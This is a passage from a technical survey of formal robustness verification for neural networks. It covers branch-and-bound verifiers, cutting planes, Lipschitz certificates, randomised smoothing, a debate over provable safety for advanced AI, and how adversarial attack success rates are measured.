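- h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a1), h1 ≤ 2·a1
- h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − a2), h2 ≤ 2·a2

These are the four cases:

| a1 | a2 | Margin | Smallest value | An input that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
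| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | (1, 0) |

The smallest margin is 0.5, so the verdict is "proved".

A solver rarely works through every case. It starts by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into the triangle linear program. In the example, this program's lowest margin is −0.5, at a1 = a2 = 0.75. Because 0.75 is neither 0 nor 1, the solver must split on one of the two variables and solve again.

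The solver's speed depends on the limits l and u, since tighter limits make the first linear program more accurate and show more neurons to be stable. Tjeng and colleagues used three techniques to improve them:

- They compute cheap interval limits first, and solve linear programs only for neurons that could still be unstable.
- They compute the limits over the norm ball rather than over all possible images.
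- They keep l and u separate. Several earlier encodings used one number M for both, so a neuron with an input between −0.1 and 2 would get the limits −2 and 2.

They measured the effect of each technique by removing it and rerunning the verifier on an MNIST network at ε = 0.1.

| Version | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| All three techniques | 3.5 s |
| Linear programs without interval limits first | 7.8 s |
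| Limits over all possible images | 58 s, plus one hour of preparation |
| One number M for both limits | 4,598 s |

The verifier also discards rival classes that cannot win, as Neurify does.

On small undefended MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier found the critical ε 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. They also compared the exact values with the bounds from incomplete verifiers. In the ℓ∞ norm, the largest radius that incomplete verifiers could certify was less than half the true critical ε.

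### Verdicts on 10,000 MNIST images

The main measurement concerns a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLU neurons and certified training. It is the network for which *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* had proved an error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues reached a definite verdict on every one of the 10,000 test images, which nobody had done before for an MNIST classifier at this radius:

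- The network misclassified 189 images without any change.
- It classified 249 images correctly, but the verifier found a counterexample.
- The verifier proved the other 9,562 robust.

The robust accuracy of this network at ε = 0.1 is therefore 95.62%, with matching upper and lower bounds. PGD had found counterexamples for 222 of the 249 vulnerable images. Of the 171 images that the earlier certificates and PGD had left undecided, 144 were robust and 27 were vulnerable. The whole test set took about 10 hours on eight processor cores, and more than 95% of the images required no splitting.

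They ran the same test on four other networks at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The error figures below include images that the network misclassifies even when they are unperturbed.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Unstable (mean) | Error shown by PGD | Error shown by the verifier | Not proved robust | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
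| Larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 46 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | 136 s |
| Fully connected, trained with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312 s |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of the time required. The first and fourth networks have the same layers, but the fourth has more than four times as many unstable neurons and took nearly 40 times as long. Among the networks without a complete set of verdicts, the largest has the smallest gap.

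PGD missed more counterexamples at larger radii. On a network of the first type trained for ε = 0.4, it found an error of 39.22%, while the true error was 48.98%. It tended to miss counterexamples when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball, where the search can reach it from only a small part of the ball.

Setting a network's smallest weights to zero can make it much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues did this to 80% of the weights in the first layer of the last network in the table and 25% of those in the second. Its ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of images not proved robust fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, and the mean verification time fell to 70 seconds. The choice of solver also matters. On the first network, the free solver GLPK left almost 4% of the images undecided, whereas Gurobi left none.

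### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound internally. Specialised verifiers use it too, but with faster bounds designed for neural networks. The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole norm ball. If it is positive, the verdict is "proved".
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0.
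3. Bound the margin in each subproblem. The chosen neuron is now linear and needs no relaxation, so the bound is usually tighter.
4. Drop every subproblem with a positive bound. If a search finds a counterexample at any point, stop with "violated".
5. Split the remaining subproblems on further neurons. When none remain, the verdict is "proved".

Branch and bound always terminates because, once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron along a path, the subproblem is linear and the verifier can compute its minimum exactly. If that minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

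Applied to the running example at ε = 1, with linear bounds, it gives:

| Subproblem | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | split on h1 |
| h1 off | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 | proved |
| h1 on | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 | split on h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | proved |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | proved |

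The second row needs no further split, because h2 alone can lower the margin by at most 2. The first split does not help in the third row, because the relaxation of h2 still allows h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 at the input (1, 1). The full proof uses three subproblems, the leaves of the search tree, instead of the four cases of the full enumeration. The saving can be far greater in larger networks, because proving a subproblem near the top of the tree covers every combination of states of the neurons not yet split.

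### β-CROWN: multipliers for the splits

Early verifiers of this kind solved a linear program for every subproblem, which is slow and hard to run on a GPU. Bound propagation is much faster, but in its basic form it uses a split only to make the chosen neuron linear. It then minimises over the whole ball, including inputs where the neuron is in the other state.

This loses information, for example in the subproblem where both neurons are on. Class B's score there is 2·x1, and its minimum over the square is −2, at x1 = −1. But both neurons can be on only if x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 0, so x1 must be at least 0 too.

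Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include such conditions through multipliers. Because neither expression can be negative in the subproblem, subtracting any non-negative multiple of them gives a valid lower limit on the score:

2·x1 − β·(x1 + x2) − β·(x1 − x2) = (2 − 2β)·x1

At β = 0, the smallest value over the square is −2, as before. It rises to −1 at β = 0.5 and to 0 at β = 1, where the bound is exact. In general, each split has its own multiplier. The verifier adjusts the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time.

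With the best multipliers and slopes, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program if both use the same limits on the hidden neurons. It can give a tighter bound by tightening those limits at the same time. β-CROWN can also detect combinations of splits that no input satisfies, because optimizing the multipliers then raises the lower bound toward infinity. Plain CROWN cannot detect these combinations, so it needs a linear-program solver to be complete.

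A graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once. The effect is visible on a common set of 100 problems for one CIFAR-10 network, with a time limit of one hour per problem. Each timeout counts as one hour in the mean times.

| Method | Mean time | Mean number of subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR branching | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR branching | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
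| β-CROWN, FSB branching | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN with cutting planes | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

β-CROWN processed more than 2,000 subproblems a second, while the version with linear programs took over two seconds for each one. The times come from different machines, so small differences would mean little, but this one is large.

The second and third rows differ only in the rule for choosing the next neuron. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses such estimates to shortlist a few neurons, then computes actual bounds for them and picks the best. The extra work more than halved the number of subproblems.

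Branching can also certify many inputs that a single relaxation cannot. Wang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network on 200 images at ε = 0.3. Linear bounds without branching certified 1% of the images. A semidefinite method certified 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, which uses branching, certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image. PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 76.5% on the share that could be certified.

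### Cutting planes

GCP-CROWN, in the last row of the table above, needs far fewer subproblems than β-CROWN because it tightens the relaxation with cutting planes before and during the search. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear condition that holds for every state the network can reach but not for some states the relaxation allows. One example is the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which gave the exact margin for the running example at ε = 1 and proves robustness there without a split.

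Mixed-integer solvers have long generated such cuts automatically. On some hard problems, an ordinary solver finished quickly because its cuts left little need for branching, while the specialised verifiers ran out of time. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines solver-generated cuts with bound propagation in a method called GCP-CROWN. It adds a multiplier to bound propagation for each cut, and a cut can involve neurons in any layers as well as the on/off variables. A mixed-integer solver with its branching switched off generates cuts on the CPU, while branch and bound runs on the GPU and uses new cuts as they arrive. The verifier works on the easiest subproblems first, so that stronger cuts are ready when it reaches the hard ones.

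PGD found counterexamples for three problems in a harder set of 30 from the 2021 verification competition. Of the other 27, the best competition tools proved 11, a mixed-integer solver with tight bounds from α-CROWN proved 15, and GCP-CROWN proved 23 (its paper also gives the figure as 22). GCP-CROWN's combination of methods therefore did better than either method alone.

The weakness of this approach is the mixed-integer solver. On a large network it may reach the time limit before it has produced a single cut. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore take cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses each subproblem that the verifier has already proved. If it proved the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off, any counterexample must have at least one of them on, so

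a1 + a3 ≥ 1

holds for every counterexample. Branch and bound would normally use that proof only in one branch of the tree, but the cut applies in all of them. Unlike an ordinary cut, it can exclude real inputs, though only ones that the verifier has already proved safe.

A cut that involves fewer neurons excludes more cases, so BICCOS tries to drop neurons that were unnecessary for the proof. In the running example, the leaf with h1 on and h2 off gives the cut a1 − a2 ≤ 0. But since h1 is at most 2, h2 being off is enough by itself for a proof, so the cut can become a2 ≥ 1.

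BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search to collect cuts early. In the example, one tree that splits only on h1 would give a1 ≥ 1, and another that splits only on h2 would give a2 ≥ 1. Together these cuts fix both neurons as on, so the main search starts with a bound of 0.5. The method works on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks that are too large for a mixed-integer solver to generate cuts.

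### Conflict learning in NeuralSAT

Solvers for logical formulas use a similar idea, called conflict-driven clause learning. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records a new clause that forbids that combination. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) applies this technique to neural networks in a verifier called NeuralSAT.

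NeuralSAT treats the state of each neuron as a true-or-false variable. A logical search assigns states to some neurons, and a second component uses a relaxation to check whether a counterexample could still exist. If not, NeuralSAT learns a clause. In the example above, the clause would be "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on", which is equivalent to the cut a1 + a3 ≥ 1. In BICCOS, the cut changes the numerical bounds, whereas NeuralSAT can use the clause to fix further neurons by logic alone. For instance, if neuron 1 is off, neuron 3 must be on.

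NeuralSAT also restarts its search from time to time and keeps the clauses it has learned. Its developers say in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that it runs on many kinds of problems without tuning its settings.

### Clipping away what is already proved

On large networks, the relaxations in branch and bound are also loose because most verifiers compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, at the start, and reuse them for every subproblem. These bounds determine how tight every relaxation is, and a split could tighten many of them. But there are usually far more hidden neurons than outputs, so recomputing all the bounds for every subproblem takes too long.

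Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, update these limits cheaply with linear conditions that the search has already produced. The running example at ε = 1 shows how. The first bound on the margin is 0.5 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore have x1 of at least 0.5, and the verifier can remove three quarters of the square. In the remaining rectangle, both neuron inputs lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The upper lines become h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and the margin is at least

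2.5 − 0.8·(z1 + z2) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1.

This proves robustness at radius 1 without any split.

The method has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs, as in the example, and then computes new limits for all neurons from stored linear bounds. For one network with between 800 and 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new round of bound propagation. Complete clipping keeps the exact shape of the remaining region and improves each neuron's limits separately, using one multiplier per condition. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, even when capped at ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

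Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. The developers reported in the 2025 competition that it cut the total running time by more than half on problems about the stability of neural network controllers.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the input region, as Charon does, and compute new bounds for each part. In the running example at ε = 1, linear bounds prove robustness after two cuts, at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5. The three resulting rectangles have lower bounds of about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1. Neuron splitting also produces three leaves.

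The two approaches differ more in larger problems. Halving the range of an input tightens the bounds on all neurons at once, which works well when there are few inputs. ACAS Xu has only five, and Zhang and colleagues note that it calls for input splitting. An MNIST image has 784, so halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds, and halving every range once would create 2^784 boxes. Splitting on neurons is usually better for problems of this size.

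Neuron splitting also finishes after a bounded number of splits, because a subproblem is exactly linear once it has no unstable neurons. Input splitting has no such bound and can take very many splits when the smallest margin is close to zero.

Among current tools, PyRAT splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for large ReLU networks, while CORA splits on both at the same time. α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN with cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. According to Ladner and colleagues, it still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks.

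### Problems that remain out of reach

None of these techniques removes the exponential worst case, and some small networks remain difficult to verify. Wang and colleagues tested an MNIST network with only eight layers of 100 neurons. β-CROWN certified 62% of the images in an average of 103 seconds each, while 82% withstood the PGD attack, which left 20% undecided. Cuts can leave such gaps open. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, GCP-CROWN raised certified accuracy only from 46.5% to 48.5%, against an upper bound of 65%.

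Far larger networks can be easier to verify if their training produced many stable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 neurons that had undergone certified training at ε = 8/255. On average, fewer than 2% of its neurons were unstable, and the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. But the network was easy to verify partly because training had sacrificed so much accuracy, and it misclassified 73% of the unperturbed images.

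Completeness also depends on the activation function being piecewise linear, as ReLU is. Splitting a ReLU neuron once makes it linear in each branch, whereas a smooth function such as the sigmoid stays curved on every smaller interval. α,β-CROWN can also branch on smooth functions, and each split improves the bound, but no fixed number of splits makes it exact.

When a complete verifier runs out of time, the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is still a sound lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, and it is often much tighter than the initial bound.

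## Certificates for large networks

The verifiers described so far compute limits for individual neurons over the norm ball. A classifier for ImageNet photographs can have millions of neurons, and these limits get looser with each layer. Two other methods avoid computing limits for each neuron. A Lipschitz certificate uses one number for the whole network, and randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input.

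### Lipschitz certificates

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. If L is such a constant for the margin, no input within ε of x has a margin below m(x) − L·ε. The classifier is therefore robust at x if

m(x) > L·ε

and the certified radius is m(x)/L. Once L is known, the check takes only milliseconds per input, according to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, who also shows that rounding errors can invalidate such certificates.

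The usual way to find L is to multiply the layers' constants. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never moves two values further apart.

In the running example, the first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The sum h1 + h2 changes by at most √2 times the distance (h1, h2) moves. So L = √2 × √2 = 2, and the margin of 2.5 at (0, 0) certifies every ℓ2 radius below 2.5/2 = 1.25.

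This is exact, since the margin is zero at (1.25, 0). It has no slack because both neurons are on there and a step in the direction (1, 0) changes their inputs in the direction (1, 1), the direction in which h1 + h2 grows fastest.

In most networks the directions do not line up like this. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs the product exceeds one million.

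Even the smallest valid L can give a smaller radius than necessary, because it has to hold where the network is steepest. At the input (−1, 0) in the running example, both neurons are off and the margin is flat. The check again certifies a radius of 1.25, but the nearest counterexample, (1.25, 0), is 2.25 away.

### Training for a tight bound

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A chain of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the individual matrices' constants. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, describes three ways to train with orthogonal weights.

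- Add a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights depart from orthogonality. This brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not guarantee it.
- Train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the weights from it, for instance as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. The conversion adds work to every training step.
- Change the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

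A small Lipschitz constant L does not give a useful certified radius if the margins are also small. With several classes, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L, because a single perturbation can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest. The loss therefore penalises any training example whose gap is below √2·L·ε, where ε is the intended radius.

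Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, with a margin of only 0.34. A large margin is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known.

The restriction reduces accuracy. ReLU also works poorly with orthogonal weights because it sets negative values to zero, which shrinks some differences between inputs. Many of these networks instead use activation functions that preserve lengths better, such as taking the absolute value or sorting neuron outputs in pairs.

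### Certificates at two billion parameters

Until recently, most networks of this type had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters.

The training algorithm for the LipNeXt network keeps the network's matrices orthogonal. An exact update needs a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, but training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

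LipNeXt also has no convolutions. It combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some channels by one position, which preserves all lengths. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

They compared LipNeXt on ImageNet with two earlier designs, LiResNet and BRONet. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

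| Network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius 36/255 (0.14) | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The clearest gain is at radius 1, where certified accuracy rose by eight percentage points. At the smaller radius, BRONet came within half a point of the largest LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of its parameters, although BRONet was also trained on generated images. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added about one point at each radius. Each radius needed a separately trained network, so the two certified accuracies in each LipNeXt row come from different networks.

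### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier and needs no access to its weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a base classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f gives most often for such noisy copies. If f gives that class with probability p, and p is above ½, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

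R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues prove that when an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In the example, this boundary lies 1.16 from x, which puts 99% of the noisy copies on the near side. As the input moves toward the boundary, that share shrinks, and it reaches one half when d = 1.16. Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so g cannot change its answer at a smaller distance.

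Smoothing the running example with σ = 0.5 gives class A a probability of about 0.9936 at (0, 0). The certified radius is then about 1.245, just under the 1.25 given by the Lipschitz certificate.

Both methods rely on a small Lipschitz constant, which LipNeXt builds into its weights and smoothing gets from the noise. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this constant gives R.

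### A statistical guarantee

For a neural network, p can only be estimated. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to compute a lower limit on p. If the limit is not above ½, the procedure abstains. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image, so 50,000 images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses.

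The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, so anyone who deploys the base network f alone has no guarantee. Each prediction from g takes many runs of f, though far fewer than certification does. Cohen and colleagues obtained an ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the image, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images.

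If only the class probabilities are known, the set of changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside it is small in high dimensions. On MNIST, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 1/28, or 0.036. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers only 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### Smoothing results on ImageNet

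In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps each.

Much of the later progress came from removing the noise before classification. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues introduced a method that removes it with a single step of a diffusion model, which normally generates images by removing noise gradually, and then labels the result with an ordinary pretrained classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observed that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately and leaves images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They used a gradient step like those in PGD to find noise that causes especially harmful errors, and retrained the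 classifier on the resulting images.

| Method | Images tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoiser and retrained classifier (2022) | 100 | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Retraining on harmful noise (2025) | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The improvement since 2019 is large, but the difference between the last two rows is less certain. A figure of 64% measured on 100 images has a sampling error of about nine points either way.

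Tests are this small because certification is slow. It took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying all 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than the 2022 method, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

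*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports an almost tenfold speed-up and higher certified accuracy. The method passes the noise through a locally linear version of the network, so its results depend on an approximation that ordinary sampling does not need.

Choosing σ is also difficult because more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so no single σ works well at both small and large radii. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each input. The proof requires σ to be constant throughout the certified ball, so they use another smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two failure probabilities are added. They report ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation than standard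 smoothing.

At radius 1, smoothing certifies about 64% of images, while the best LipNeXt model certifies 22.4%. However, the Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs one run of the network instead of thousands.

### Transformers and other large architectures

Smoothing also works when the base classifier is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Hedayatnia and colleagues retrained a vision transformer with 87 million parameters. Attention layers make Lipschitz certificates much harder to obtain for transformers.

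An attention layer replaces each part of the input, called a token, with a weighted average of all tokens, and computes the weights from products of tokens. Suppose the tokens are three numbers, q, t and −t, and in the average that replaces q, each token's weight is proportional to e raised to q times that token. At q = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. Near that point, the average changes (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as q. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t grows, so no single Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs.

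Researchers have designed forms of attention with a bounded constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Bound propagation has an advantage here because it only needs bounds inside one norm ball, where the slope is finite. It still has to relax the products, and a relaxation that treats the two factors separately ignores any dependence between them. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, for example, such a relaxation allows x·y to be as low as −1, even when x and y are the same quantity and their product cannot be negative.

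The 2026 verification competition tested neuron-level tools on benchmarks that included small vision transformers and VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as a participant in every benchmark, and ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, entered both the vision transformer and VGG16 benchmarks. Participation shows only that a tool can load the network and attempt the questions. Each benchmark has a total time limit of six hours, and a solved robustness question gives a proof or a counterexample for one image at one perturbation radius.

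Text poses a further problem because it has no pixel values to change by small amounts. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate that measures distance in edits, so its radius is a number of insertions, deletions and replacements. The certificate suits a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but a chatbot can give many acceptable answers to one question, so someone must first define which answers count as failures.

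### Can proofs support safety claims about advanced AI?

Some researchers hope to prove far more than robustness. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within the model. For a machine that synthesises DNA, the proof would show that the risk of harmful uses stays below a stated limit. They want guarantees rather than estimates because an adversary may look for the cases that testing missed.

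Critics reply that a proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. They point to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or hardware faults such as a defective transistor. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

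The critics also doubt that anyone can build the necessary models soon. Predicting the harm from a new virus would require a detailed simulation of the human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A model also needs data about the current state of the world. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

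Defenders of the proposal accept some of this criticism of the boldest claims, such as those of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in a related paper. But they say the critics overlook narrower goals, such as proving that a synthesiser will not make certain known pathogens, or that a computer rejects every login without the right credentials. Neither proof requires simulating a body.

This reply is convincing for properties that a machine can check directly, but it limits what the proof guarantees. A synthesiser that provably refuses every sequence on a list could still produce a dangerous sequence that isn't on it. The dispute depends largely on whether people can specify the harm they want to exclude.

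The two sides also differ on how much AI will help. Critics expect it to make a decisive difference only after the danger has arrived. AI can already help with the proofs. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop a machine-checked theory of rounding errors in Lipschitz certificates. But that theory concerns a network and an arithmetic with exact definitions, and a proof checker cannot establish whether a model of the world is accurate.

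Robustness verification avoids the modelling problem because the network is a fixed list of numbers and the norm ball is a precisely defined set. But each proof covers only the neighbourhood of a single input, so the safety claims it supports are narrow.

A fast method can partly make up for this by certifying each new input as it arrives. The operator then learns that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can also receive a certificate for an input it confidently misclassifies, which guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

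## What attack success rates show about undefended networks

Suppose a network classifies 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds counterexamples for 9,800 of those 9,900. The attack success rate excludes images the network already misclassified, so it is 9,800/9,900, or 98.99%. The network still classifies 100 images correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy, measured over all 10,000, is 1%.

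Papers define attack success differently. Djilani and colleagues count every input whose predicted label the attack changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Others report only the error rate under attack, which is 99% in this example. The two figures are close because the network is accurate. If a network has 60% accuracy without an attack, an attack that changes no labels has a success rate of zero, but the error rate under attack is 40%.

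### Conditions that change the rate

An attack's success rate depends on what the attack has to achieve. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and let it use whatever radius worked. It changed the label of every photograph, but it succeeded on 2% when it had to produce a randomly chosen label and on none when it had to produce the hardest label to reach.

An attack may fail only because it needs too much computation. JSMA, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, compares pairs of input values to find the pair whose change most helps the attack. On ImageNet this would take about 2^36 operations at every step, so Carlini and Wagner recorded a success rate of 0%.

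Image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and rounding to the nearest one can undo a counterexample when the changes are small. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded their images before counting successes. If rounding undid a counterexample, they searched the neighbouring whole-number images, and this search never failed.

An attack also does worse if it is computed without part of the system. Hummel and colleagues took PGD counterexamples for their undefended MNIST network at ε = 0.15 and reduced each image to 16 grey levels before classifying it. Accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. The higher figure may overstate how much the grey-level reduction helps, because the PGD attack was computed without it.

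The choice of inputs can make an attack success rate meaningless. Ladner and colleagues describe a vision transformer benchmark whose designers removed every image for which a long PGD attack found a counterexample, as well as the images that a simple verifier could prove robust. The share of "violated" verdicts on the remaining images is therefore a poor measure of the networks' general robustness.

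### Distances on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image from all three datasets, for every choice of target. They set no limit on the radius, so the informative result is the average size of the change:

| Network | Norm | Any wrong label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
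| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

(The ℓ2 distance of 3.47 given earlier for MNIST comes from the paper's separate comparison of loss functions.)

On ImageNet, a change of 0.004 is one step on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to see. Fooling the MNIST network took about 33 steps. It could also be fooled by changing an average of 8.5 of an image's 784 pixels, if each could change by any amount.

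The average CIFAR-10 distances for attacks that accept any wrong label are too low because they include the images that the network misclassified from the start, about 20% of the total, which needed no change. Without these images, the average ℓ∞ distance would be about 0.0115 instead of 0.0092. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network had classified correctly.

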